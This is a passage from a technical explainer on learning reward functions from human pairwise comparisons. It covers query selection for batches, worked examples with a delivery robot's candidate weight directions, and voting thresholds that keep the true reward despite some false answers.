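# Batched preference queries and voting rules in reward inference

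## Learning a reward function from comparisons

In preference-based reward learning, a machine infers what a person wants by asking them to choose between behaviours. A robot's control program might show its user two short clips and ask which is better. Each reply rules out some guesses about the user's wishes or makes them less likely, and after enough replies the program can act on the guesses that are left. Asking one question at a time is slow, so many systems ask several together. The answers can then count as votes for or against each guess, which is useful because people sometimes answer wrongly.

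A reward function gives each behaviour a score, with higher scores for behaviours that are more wanted. A behaviour here is the sequence of states a machine passes through and the actions it takes, which robotics papers call a trajectory. Engineers often write reward functions by hand, but this works badly for many tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A designer can write a rule that roughly captures either task, but the robot will often find a way to score well without doing what the designer wanted. People tend to recognise a well-scrambled egg when they see one, and learning from comparisons relies on that ability.

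### Why people compare instead of scoring

A preference query asks a person which of two behaviours is better. The answer names one of the two, so it carries one bit of information. Some systems allow other answers. Christiano's participants could also mark two clips as equally good or say that they could not compare them, and the software dropped the pairs they could not compare.

People are bad at giving scores, although a score would seem more informative than a comparison. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) starts from the observation that people cannot reliably put a number on a robot's trajectory. Christiano and colleagues found consistent comparisons much easier to get from people than consistent scores.

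Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested the two methods in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 participants in each. Some participants, chosen at random, estimated numbers, such as the area of a circle or the distance between two cities. The others saw the same items in pairs and picked the larger. The researchers converted the estimates into comparisons so that they could measure both groups' errors in the same way. For circles, people who compared directly were wrong 6% of the time, and people who gave numbers were wrong 18% of the time. For city distances, the error rates were 17% and 46%, and the median completion times were 84 and 305 seconds. The gap was sometimes smaller, as in judging which text had more spelling mistakes (40% against 46%), but direct comparison produced fewer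 errors in all seven tasks. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by first scoring each in their heads and then comparing the scores.

The pattern seems to hold beyond circles. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), participants judged clips of computer-generated gestures. The reliability between raters was 0.77 for pairwise choices and 0.62 for rating scales, and the pairwise pages took about six seconds less. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings both ways. Agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts had made far more comparisons than ratings, but the gap remained when the researchers equalised the counts. A likely reason is calibration, since one expert's 4 is another expert's 3, and comparisons don't require experts to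 agree on what a 4 means.

Comparisons also have drawbacks. A score between 0 and 100 can carry much more information than the single bit from a comparison, and in the statistical analysis by Shah and colleagues, comparisons do better only when their errors are low enough to make up for that. High agreement can also reflect easy questions. Annotators in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) agreed on 95% of their comparisons, partly because the two items in many pairs differed widely in quality. Comparisons alone also don't set an absolute scale, so Zhao and colleagues still needed ratings to determine how good a painting was. A learner that only has to pick the best available behaviour mostly doesn't need an absolute scale.

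### What one answer rules out

The learner begins with a candidate set (also called the hypothesis space or version space), which contains the reward functions not yet ruled out. The learner assumes that this set includes the true reward, the reward function that represents what the person wants.

*Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (2026) includes a case where the only unknown is the point at which reward peaks, and reward falls off equally on either side. A preference for x over y then shows only that the peak is on x's side of their midpoint. If someone with this kind of reward function prefers a room at 19 °C to one at 23 °C, their ideal temperature is below 21 °C, which rules out every candidate above 21 °C. After several answers, the remaining candidates are those on the preferred option's side of every midpoint.

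Usually there is more than one thing to care about, and the simplest reward function that allows for this is linear:

R = w·φ

Here φ(A) is a list of numbers, called features, that describe behaviour A. In the driving simulator that Biyik and colleagues use, the features cover the car's speed, its heading, and its distances to the nearest lane and to the other vehicle. The list w holds one weight per feature, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The learner can compute the features but is not given w.

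A person with weights w prefers A to B when w·φ(A) is greater than w·φ(B), which is the same as

w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0

If w and the difference φ(A) − φ(B) are drawn as arrows from a common origin, their dot product is positive exactly when the angle between them is less than 90°. So the answer "A" keeps only the half of the weight space on the same side as the difference arrow, and the answer "B" keeps the other half. The boundary between the halves is flat and passes through the origin at right angles to the difference arrow. It is a line when there are two features and a plane when there are three.

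Doubling every weight doubles every score and changes no preference, so these answers can reveal only the direction of w. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) therefore restricts candidate weight vectors to a sphere of radius 1, where each new answer can rule out part of the remaining region.

The learner keeps track of a whole region, rather than only its best guess, because the best guess can be right without the learner knowing it. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) points out that a single answer can, by luck, leave a region whose average direction, the learner's best guess, is exactly right.

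Linear rewards remain a standard baseline because they are tractable, as *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) notes. However, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) argues that a weighted sum of hand-picked features cannot express many of the things people want. A neural network can express more, and Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, apply the same test to networks, keeping a candidate if it scores the preferred behaviour at least as high as the other one. The boundary between kept and rejected candidates has a different shape for networks because their weights multiply one another. Suppose the first feature passes through two weights in turn, u and then v, so that R = u·v·φ₁ + φ₂. If A has one unit more of the first feature than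 B and one unit less of the second, and the person prefers A, the candidates that stay are those with u·v ≥ 1. That boundary is a hyperbola, and the surviving region has two separate pieces, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The boundary for a network with thousands of weights cannot be drawn, but the learner can still easily check which side a candidate falls on by scoring both behaviours with it and comparing the results.

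### Twelve candidate directions

Suppose a delivery robot's reward depends on two features, its speed and the clearance it leaves around people. The candidate set holds twelve weight vectors, spaced every 30° from 0° to 330°. The candidate at 0° rewards only speed, the one at 90° rewards only clearance, and the one at 180° penalizes speed. The true reward is the candidate at 60°, which puts a weight of 0.50 on speed and 0.87 on clearance.

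Suppose route A has speed 0.9 and clearance 0.4, and route B has speed 0.15 and clearance 0.2. The difference is (0.75, 0.2), an arrow at about 15°. The answer "A" is consistent with every candidate within 90° of that arrow: 300°, 330°, 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°. When the arrow points midway between two neighbouring candidates, as it does here, no candidate lies on the boundary, and either answer is consistent with six of the twelve candidates and contradicts the other six.

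With well-chosen queries and no mistakes, the set shrinks fast:

| Query | Direction of φ(A) − φ(B) | True answer | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15° | A | 300°, 330°, 0°, 30°, 60°, 90° |
| 2 | 105° | A | 30°, 60°, 90° |
| 3 | 135° | A | 60°, 90° |
| 4 | 165° | B | 60° |

Three answers with two options each can distinguish at most eight candidates, so no method can guarantee finding the right one among twelve with fewer than four answers. If every answer halves the set of remaining candidates, ten answers are enough for 1,024. This method, called binary search, needs a query that splits the remaining candidates evenly at each step. With half-spaces, such a query may not exist, according to *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009). Finding queries that split the candidates nearly evenly is a separate problem.

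An answer is false if it contradicts the person's own reward function. Suppose the person's second answer is falsely "B". The remaining candidates are then 300°, 330° and 0°. The true reward has been removed, and no later answer can restore it because the learner only removes candidates. Xie and colleagues prove in general that the true reward stays in the set if every answer is true, and that a single false answer removes it permanently.

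The learner may also fail to detect the false answer. Suppose it then asks two sensible queries, with differences at 45° and 75°, and the person truthfully answers "A" to both. The only remaining candidate is 0°, which agrees with all four answers, including the false one. An empty candidate set would have shown that something was wrong, but this learner ends up with complete confidence in a reward function that rewards speed and gives no weight to keeping clear of people.

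False answers are also common enough to matter. In the five tasks with a known right answer, the direct comparisons that Shah and colleagues collected were wrong between 6% and 40% of the time. Even if only one answer in ten is false and the errors are independent, the chance that four answers are all true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and for forty answers it is about 1.5%. So the strict rule, which discards a candidate at its first disagreement, is reliable only when respondents make almost no errors.

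### Answers as probabilities

One remedy is to stop treating an answer as proof. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives the chance that a person prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The chance that A is preferred depends only on how much its reward exceeds the alternative's. The chance is 50% when the rewards are equal and 73% when A's is higher by 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Under this model, an answer makes the candidate reward functions that predicted it more credible and the others less credible, but never eliminates any.

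*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) turns each error-free answer into a linear inequality and solves for weights that satisfy all the inequalities. For noisy answers, it fits the weights with a Bradley–Terry model.

The length of w matters here, although it made no difference to the half-space test. Tripling every weight turns a lead of 1 into a lead of 3, which raises the predicted probability that the person chooses the better behaviour to 95%. A longer w in the same direction describes a person with the same tastes who makes fewer mistakes.

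The model also implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap between two behaviours grows. That is plausible when mistakes come from uncertainty about which behaviour is better, but much less so when they come from pressing the wrong key. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random picks between the two clips, so the chance of a wrong answer never falls below 5%, however large the gap.

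### Batches and rounds

The third query in the table above made sense only after the first two had been answered. When each query depends on earlier answers, the learner has to update its candidates and search for a good new query after every answer, while the person waits. It also cannot put its queries to several people at once.

The learner can instead choose a batch of queries together, before it knows any of their answers. The batch size, N, is the number of queries in the batch. A round consists of choosing a batch, collecting its answers and updating the candidate set. Biyik and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both use batches of ten in most of their experiments.

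When N answers arrive at once, the learner needs a rule for combining them. If it applies the strict rule to each answer in turn, a single false answer can eliminate the true reward. It could instead keep a candidate that most of the batch supports, even if a few answers contradict it. A larger N reduces waiting and allows more work in parallel, but the learner then chooses more of its questions without the person's latest answers, so Biyik and colleagues expect it to need more questions in total.

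## Choosing the questions in a batch

Scoring every available query on its own and taking the N best usually gives a poor batch, because the highest-scoring queries tend to be near-copies of one another and most of their answers repeat the same information. Also, no query can be chosen using the answers to others in the same batch. Choosing the queries carefully can largely prevent the repetition, but it can only partly make up for the missing answers.

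### Asking where the candidates disagree

The learner first needs a score for a single query, and a simple one measures disagreement among the remaining candidates. If they all predict the same answer, a truthful reply removes none of them. Xie and colleagues therefore ask about two behaviours only when the remaining candidates rank them differently, so that either answer removes some candidates.

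When the reward functions are neural networks, there are too many candidates to check one by one. The learner uses an ensemble instead, a sample of M reward functions that stands for the whole candidate set. Each member scores both behaviours and votes for the one it scores higher. If n⁺ members vote for the first behaviour and n⁻ for the second, then

disagreement = 4 · n⁺ · n⁻ / M²

The score is 0 when the members are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. (The published formula has the batch size where M belongs, evidently a slip, since an even split would not otherwise score 1.)

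Xie and colleagues use an ensemble of 16 and ask a query only if it scores above 0.75. The learner therefore rejects a query with a 4–12 split, which scores exactly 0.75 (4 · 4 · 12 / 256), but asks one with a 5–11 split, which scores 0.86. If the ensemble represents the candidate set well, either answer to a 5–11 query contradicts at least 5/16 (about 31%) of the candidates.

The program randomly pairs a segment of a newly generated behaviour with a segment of an older one, tests the pair against the threshold, and repeats until ten pairs have passed. It never compares those ten with one another, so any variety in the batch comes from the random pairing. In a small test on a simulated walking robot, with error-free answers, Xie and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 0.5 and 0.75 and found that selecting by disagreement sped up learning.

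The idea is older than preference learning. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced it in 1992 as query by committee, in which several models vote on each unlabelled example and the learner requests labels for those on which the models disagree.

### How much an answer can reveal

Counting votes ignores how confident each prediction is. Suppose half of an ensemble gives behaviour A a 90% chance of being preferred and the other half gives it 10%. The answer will be strong evidence for one half against the other. Now suppose the two halves give 51% and 49%. The votes still split evenly and the disagreement score is again 1, but both halves predict a near tie, so the answer will be close to random whichever half is right.

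Mutual information separates the two cases. It builds on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

The sum runs over the possibilities, each with probability p. Twelve equally likely candidates have an entropy of log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits. The mutual information between an answer and the reward weights w is the amount by which the learner expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about w:

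I(answer; w) = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

E is the average over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. If answers are error-free and a query splits the twelve candidates 6–6, either answer leaves six, with an entropy of 2.58 bits. The mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for a query with two possible answers. A 3–9 split gives 0.81 bits.

The same quantity can be calculated from the other side, as the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if w were known:

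I(answer; w) = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

With an ensemble, the first term is the entropy of the average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the members' predictions. The difference is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the members at 90% and 10%, and about 0.0003 bits for those at 51% and 49%.

Earlier work by Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used a different score. It looked for the query whose less helpful answer would still remove the most probability from the learner's beliefs about w. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a query comparing two identical behaviours ties for the top score, even though its mutual information is zero. Every candidate w gives each answer a 50% chance, so either answer counts as removing half of the probability, and no query can guarantee removing more. Bıyık and colleagues switched to mutual information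 after a 2019 study found failures in the older method.

### Why good questions make a bad batch

The delivery robot's twelve candidate directions show the trouble with near-copies. Before any answers arrive, a query whose difference arrow points at 13°, 17°, 45° or 105° splits the candidates 6–6 and is worth 1 bit. In pairs, these queries have very different values, assuming error-free answers:

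| Two queries | How they divide the candidates | Joint information |
|---|---|---|
| 13° and 17° | 6, 6 | 1 bit |
| 17° and 45° | 5, 5, 1, 1 | 1.65 bits |
| 17° and 105° | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 bits |

The queries at 13° and 17° split the candidates in the same way, so the second answer adds nothing. All four queries have the same individual score, so scoring them one at a time cannot detect this redundancy.

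A small change to a behaviour barely changes a query's score, so near-copies of the best query also rank near the top. *Batch Active Learning via Coordinated Matching* (Azimi, Fern and colleagues, 2012) describes the same effect in classification, where the examples with the most uncertain predictions often form tight clusters.

A learner can also waste a question by choosing it before seeing the answers to earlier ones. The third question to the robot's user, at 135°, was useful only because the second answer was "A". If it had been "B", all three remaining candidates would have predicted the same answer at 135°. A learner that puts all three questions in one batch takes that risk.

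The best one-at-a-time strategy can never do worse than the best batch, as Azimi and colleagues point out, because any batch can also be asked one question at a time. Their method is meant to approximate one-at-a-time selection by simulating it. It picks one example with an ordinary sequential rule, draws a plausible label for it from the current model, updates the model as if the label were real, and continues until it has a full set. It repeats this many times with different simulated labels, then chooses a batch whose members lie close to the examples in the simulated sets. Azimi and colleagues report good results on eight classification datasets, but the method needs a current model whose guesses about the labels are already reasonable.

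A more direct approach is to calculate the mutual information between w and all N answers together, then choose the batch with the highest value. This accounts for redundancy automatically, but there are far too many batches to search. Biyik and colleagues generate 500,000 random pairs of behaviours and keep the 200 with the highest individual scores. There are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 of those 200. A computer checking a million batches per second would need about 700 years, and each check has to average over the 1,024 possible patterns of ten answers.

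### Five ways to fill a batch

Biyik and colleagues compare five shortcuts, the first four of which appeared in the 2018 paper. All five use the individual scores, and all but the first also judge how similar two queries are by the distance between their difference arrows φ(A) − φ(B).

**Greedy selection** takes the N queries with the highest scores, as if their answers were independent. Bıyık and Sadigh illustrate the result with sixteen queries drawn as points on a plane, from which each method chooses five. Greedy selection chooses five points close together near the middle, where the scores are highest.

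**Medoid selection** divides the shortlist of 200 queries into N clusters and takes the medoid of each, which is the query with the smallest average distance to the others in its cluster. The cluster's average point would not work, because there may be no pair of behaviours with exactly that difference.

**Boundary medoid selection** spreads the batch further. It discards every query inside the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would form if stretched around all the points. It then clusters the queries on the outline and takes the medoids. In the sixteen-point illustration, seven points lie on the outline and the method keeps five of them. The discarded queries may include some with very high scores.

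**Successive elimination** finds the two closest queries in the shortlist, removes the one with the lower score, and repeats until N remain. Suppose the delivery robot has four queries to choose from and needs a batch of two (the scores are invented):

| Query | Difference in speed | Difference in clearance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 bits |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.68 bits |
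| 3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.60 bits |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.50 bits |

Greedy selection would take queries 1 and 2, which are nearly the same question. Successive elimination starts with those two because they are the closest pair, only 0.1 apart, and removes query 2. The closest remaining pair is 3 and 4, so it removes query 4, leaving 1 and 3 as the batch.

The query with the highest score always survives this process, since it never loses a comparison. Bıyık and Sadigh use that fact to prove that both greedy selection and successive elimination need at most N · ln(1/ε) times as many queries as the best one-at-a-time strategy to come within a fraction ε of what that strategy removes. For batches of ten and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 23 times as many queries, so it guarantees little in practice. The bound is also the same for redundant and varied batches, because the proof assumes that the other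 N − 1 queries in each batch contribute nothing.

**Determinantal point processes** handle score and similarity in a single calculation. A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over sets that favours sets of dissimilar items. The learner builds a table L with one row and one column per query. In its simplest form, the entry for queries i and j is

Lᵢⱼ = qᵢ · Sᵢⱼ · qⱼ

Here q is a query's score, and S is a similarity that equals 1 for identical arrows and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

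Sᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σ²)

The distance between the arrows is d, and σ sets how quickly similarity fades. The probability of choosing a set is proportional to the determinant of the part of the table that belongs to it. For queries 1 and 2 that determinant is

L₁₁ · L₂₂ − L₁₂ · L₂₁

With σ = 0.3, the similarity between queries 1 and 2 is 0.946, and their determinant is 0.490 × 0.462 − 0.450² ≈ 0.024. The similarity between queries 1 and 3 is 0.135, and their determinant is 0.490 × 0.360 − 0.057² ≈ 0.173, about seven times as large. Queries 1 and 4 are even further apart, but query 4 has a lower score, so their determinant is 0.122. The best batch is again 1 and 3.

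The determinant is also the squared area of a parallelogram whose side lengths are the two scores. As the queries become more similar, the angle between the sides narrows and the area shrinks toward zero. The full version of the method raises the scores to a power that sets how much informativeness counts relative to variety.

The goal is to choose the set with the largest determinant, but no known fast method always finds it. Biyik and colleagues therefore start with an empty batch and repeatedly add whichever query makes the determinant largest. They also give an algorithm with a better guarantee, but found it too slow for large batches.

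Swapping the two behaviours in a query reverses its arrow. A rule that measures similarity by the distance between arrows therefore treats the same question asked in both orders as two very different queries, although their answers carry the same information. A program can avoid this by fixing the order of the options, for example by always making the first feature's difference positive.

### Which method did best

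Biyik and colleagues tested the methods on five simulated tasks: a robot arm reaching for an object, a car in traffic, a machine tossing an object at baskets, a spacecraft landing (Lunar Lander) and a swimming robot. For each task they drew 100 random weight vectors to serve as true rewards. A simulated user answered every query without error, although the learner still assumed that answers could be wrong. Each method had six batches of ten queries, except on Lunar Lander, where it had nine batches because the task's six features made learning harder. After each batch, they measured the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the true ones, which is 1 when they point the same way. They plotted this cosine against the number of batches and compared the methods by the area under the curve, which is larger when a method learns early and when its final weights are close to the true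 ones.

They also included simulated annealing, a general search method that makes random changes to a batch and gradually stops accepting those that make it worse. They used it to maximise the joint information directly, but limited its running time to that of the slowest of the five shortcuts.

The overall order, from best to worst, was determinantal point process, successive elimination, simulated annealing, boundary medoids, medoids and greedy. The determinantal method beat every other method on four tasks (p < 0.005), and successive elimination did best on Lunar Lander. Some of the lower places also varied by task. Boundary medoids beat simulated annealing on the swimming robot, simulated annealing matched successive elimination on the car, and medoids did no better than greedy on Lunar Lander.

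Greedy selection finished last even though it picks the queries with the highest individual scores, which is good evidence that redundancy matters. The choice between the top two methods is less clear, because the determinantal method won more often but needs a value for σ and a weight for the scores, while successive elimination needs neither.

The users in this comparison never made mistakes. When users do make mistakes, repeating a question can add information. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others. One answer to an evenly split query gives 0.53 bits, and asking the same question again adds 0.21 bits, whereas it would add nothing if answers were error-free. A different query that splits both halves evenly would add another 0.53 bits, so variety is still better, though by a smaller margin. Near-copies may add less information than calculated here,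 because a person who misjudges one pair of clips will probably misjudge a very similar pair too.

### Covering every direction

In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) choose batches with optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics that studies which measurements to take. Their method assumes a linear reward. It summarises the questions asked so far in a matrix V, which starts as a multiple of the identity matrix. Asking a query with difference arrow x adds x·xᵀ, the table of products of every pair of entries in x, to V. A larger determinant of V means a smaller region of plausible weight vectors. Choosing queries to make this determinant as large as possible is called D-optimal design.

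Take two features and let V start as the identity matrix, with determinant 1. A query along the first feature, x = (1, 0), raises the determinant to 2. Repeating that query raises it to 3, while following it with a query along the second feature, x = (0, 1), raises it to 4. The method therefore favours variety without a separate measure of similarity. It also treats a query and its reversed copy as the same question, because x·xᵀ does not change when x changes sign.

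The answers do not appear in V, so the learner can plan a whole batch in advance and know exactly how much each query will add by this measure. But the measure does not discount queries whose answers the learner can already predict.

The learner first collects pairs of behaviours without asking about any of them. It stops collecting when asking about all of them would raise the determinant by a set factor, so the batch size isn't fixed. It then selects queries one at a time, each time taking the one that raises the determinant most, and it may select the same query more than once. Once the selected queries reach the determinant that asking about every collected pair once would have given, it sends the batch out for answers. If a few queries reach that level, the person isn't asked about the remaining pairs. Selecting one at a time is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of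 the largest possible gain in the logarithm of the determinant.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. They used ten runs and generated preferences from the task's built-in reward. The version with selected queries reached the highest reward and used far fewer queries than the version that queried every pair. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one simple task with no human answers. An earlier theoretical result shows that in the worst case the number of queries must grow in proportion to the number of training rounds, so the saving depends on the problem.

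### Deciding which questions need a person

When the learner is training a language model, it has a cheaper option for easy questions, which is to let the ensemble answer them. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, use disagreement to decide which questions to send to the outside judge and which to keep. For each prompt, the language model writes 20 responses, and each of 20 small reward models votes for its favourite. The method scores the prompt by vote entropy:

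VE = −Σ (vⱼ/K) · ln(vⱼ/K)

Here vⱼ is the number of votes for response j and K is the number of voters. With 20 voters, the vote entropy is 0 if all agree, 0.69 for a 10–10 split, and 0.95 for a 12–4–4 split. With only two options, vote entropy ranks queries in the same order as the disagreement score of Xie and colleagues, but it also works with more than two.

Each batch contains 128 prompts. The program sorts them by vote entropy, tries every cut between a low group and a high group, and picks the one that best separates the two averages while keeping both groups reasonably large. This is Otsu's method, which comes from image processing. Prompts in the high group go to the judge, and the ensemble labels the rest.

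The program also chooses the two responses to compare. For the judge, it takes the response that one randomly chosen reward model scores highest and pairs it with the response whose score difference from it is most uncertain across the ensemble. When the ensemble supplies the label, the program uses the pair for which the ensemble's prediction is most confident. In both cases it drops pairs whose two responses get nearly equal scores from the individual reward models, for the same reason that mutual information discounts them. The reward models train only on the judge's labels, so the ensemble's labels don't affect their training.

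Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with three other methods. Online DPO has the language model write two responses to each prompt and asks the judge about every pair. COPO adds a bonus for unusual responses. SEA, the closest to AERO, also uses an ensemble, which labels some of the pairs, but it does not use disagreement to pick the prompts. The table gives each trained model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's responses with a fixed set of reference responses. The number in brackets is how many questions the judge was asked during training.

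| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AERO | 11.7% (27,300) | 15.3% (31,500) | 44.4% (18,300) |
| SEA | 11.5% (45,300) | 14.2% (45,300) | 44.4% (27,300) |
| COPO | 11.1% (64,000) | 12.5% (64,000) | 38.9% (38,400) |
| Online DPO | 8.8% (64,000) | 12.9% (64,000) | 40.5% (38,400) |

AERO used 30% to 40% fewer questions than SEA and about half as many as the other two. Its win rate was clearly higher than SEA's on the Qwen model but roughly the same on the two Llama models. The 8B results come from a single run.

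When the researchers sent the judge the same share of prompts but picked them at random, performance was worse at every number of questions, so disagreement does identify the prompts worth asking about. The automatic cut-off matters much less. Sending a fixed 46% of prompts, chosen for the highest vote entropy, led to practically the same final win rate against the model's starting version. In a single run, sending only 15% reached a win rate of 66.2% with 10,400 questions, while AERO reached 63.8% to 64.6% with about 27,000. Otsu's method therefore seems to use many more questions than necessary, although finding a better share means running the training several times.

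The researchers checked 6,381 of the ensemble's own labels against the judge, and 76.4% agreed. The judge was a reward model that always gives the same answer to the same question, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with people who make mistakes.

AERO also scores each prompt separately, without checking whether prompts in a batch are similar. This may do little harm when the prompts are drawn at random from a large, varied collection. But a robot comparing thousands of slightly different trajectories is much more likely to fill a batch with near-duplicates.

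## Counting answers as votes

The learner can tolerate some false answers in a batch by counting how many answers each candidate reward function is consistent with and removing the candidates whose counts are too low.

Xie and colleagues define this vote count for any reward function, linear or not. Let θ stand for a candidate's parameters (in the linear case, its weights w). Let Aⱼ be the behaviour that answer j names as better, and Bⱼ the other one. The vote count is

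V(θ) = Σ H(R_θ(Aⱼ) − R_θ(Bⱼ))

The sum runs over the N answers in the batch. H(x) is 1 if x is zero or positive and 0 if x is negative, so each answer counts as one vote for every candidate consistent with it. The published definition gives H the value 1 in both cases, which is evidently a misprint. Each candidate's vote count is a whole number from 0 to N.

Since a tie counts as agreement, a reward function that gives all behaviours the same score gets N votes in every batch, and no voting rule removes it. Restricting the weights of linear candidates to a sphere of radius 1 excludes it, because its weights are all zero.

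The count also ignores the size of a disagreement, so a candidate loses one vote whether it scores the rejected behaviour slightly or far higher. *Guaranteed robust nonlinear minimax estimation* describes a similar approach to sensor data, in which a preset number of measurements can be wrong by any amount without changing the estimate.

### Setting the threshold

A voting rule keeps θ if V(θ) is at least some threshold t. Three choices of t matter most here (⌊x⌋ means x rounded down):

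| Rule | Threshold t | t for a batch of five | False answers tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | N | 5 | 0 |
| Tolerant rule with γ = 0.2 | ⌊(1 − γ)N⌋ | 4 | 1 |
| Simple majority, odd N | (N + 1)/2 | 3 | 2 |

Unanimity applies the strict rule to a whole batch. The tolerant rule, from Xie and colleagues, has a conservativeness level, γ, which is the largest share of false answers the designer wants to allow for. This is a worst-case guess and may differ from the real error rate, which nobody knows. Setting γ to 0 gives unanimity, and setting it to 0.4 with a batch of five gives simple majority.

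### Five answers, one of them false

In this example, the delivery robot has the same twelve candidate directions, but the true reward is the candidate at 30°, which gives speed a weight of 0.87 and clearance a weight of 0.50. Each answer approves the six candidates within 90° of the arrow that runs from the rejected behaviour to the preferred one. A batch of five answers produces arrows at 105°, 315°, 75°, 345° and 225°. The last answer is false, because a truthful reply to the same query would have produced the opposite arrow, at 45°.

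| Candidate | 105° | 315° | 75° | 345° | 225° (false) | Vote count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **30° (true)** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **4** |
| 60° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 120° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 150° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 210° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 240° | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
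| 270° | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 300° | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 330° | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

No candidate has five votes, so requiring unanimity eliminates them all. A threshold of four votes leaves only the true reward, and a threshold of three leaves six candidates: 0°, 30°, 60°, 150°, 270° and 300°.

Those six weight vectors lie in three separate groups, so their average is a poor estimate of the true reward. If the learner adds them up, the sum points at exactly 0°, so its best guess rewards speed and gives no weight to clearance. The robot would act on that guess even though the true reward is in the set.

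The tolerant rule did so well partly because the batch contained exactly as many false answers as the rule allowed for. If the fifth answer had been true, the counts for 0°, 30° and 60° would have been 4, 5 and 4. Unanimity would then have left only the true reward, while a threshold of four would have left all three candidates.

It also matters which answer is false. Suppose the first answer is false and the other four are true, so that the arrows point at 285°, 315°, 75°, 345° and 45°. The candidate at 0° now gets all five votes, and those at 30° and 330° get four each. Requiring unanimity would select 0°, which is wrong, and the votes would not reveal the error. A threshold of four keeps the true reward but also keeps two wrong candidates.

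### Why the tolerant rule keeps the true reward

The true reward agrees with every true answer. If k of the N answers are false, its vote count is therefore at least N − k. Suppose that k is at most ⌈γN⌉, which is γN rounded up. Then

V(true reward) ≥ N − ⌈γN⌉ = ⌊N − γN⌋ = ⌊(1 − γ)N⌋ = t

The first equality holds because N is a whole number, so rounding up the amount subtracted from it is the same as rounding down the difference. The true reward reaches the threshold and stays in the candidate set. If it was in the set at the start and the same limit holds in every batch, it remains there after any number of rounds.

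Slides by Xie and colleagues show this on a map with the vote count written in each region. When one of three answers is false, a threshold of three votes removes the true reward, while a threshold of two keeps it.

The proof holds whether false answers are accidental or malicious, and the learner never has to identify them. The definition of γ does limit their number, although Xie and colleagues state the result as holding "regardless of false human preference". If a batch contains more than ⌈γN⌉ false answers, the true reward falls below the threshold and the learner loses it permanently, as it would under the strict rule.

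The rule also removes as many candidates after a single batch as any rule with this guarantee can. If a candidate that reaches the threshold were the true reward, at most ⌈γN⌉ of the answers would be false, which the assumption permits. The learner cannot exclude that possibility, so a rule that removed the candidate would sometimes remove the true reward.

### Approval voting without a single winner

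The count resembles approval voting, where each voter marks every acceptable candidate and the candidate with the most marks wins. Here each answer acts as a voter, approving about half of the candidates in a symmetric set such as the twelve directions. The learner could keep only the winner, as an election does, and would then not need to choose γ. In the table above, this would have selected the true reward.

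Choosing the candidate with the most votes would fail in the robot's first example with a false answer, where the candidate at 0° gets four votes and the true reward, at 60°, gets three. At γ = 0.2, a batch of four has a threshold of ⌊3.2⌋ = 3, so the learner keeps every candidate with at least three votes: 330°, 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°. The strict rule appeared to narrow the candidates further, but this set still includes the true reward, and the learner can ask more questions.

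### Why a majority removes only half

Simple majority tolerates the most false answers of the three rules, but it can remove very little. For a linear reward, reversing every weight reverses every preference. If w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) is positive, the same expression with −w is negative. So unless there is a tie, each answer gives a vote to exactly one of w and −w, and

V(w) + V(−w) = N

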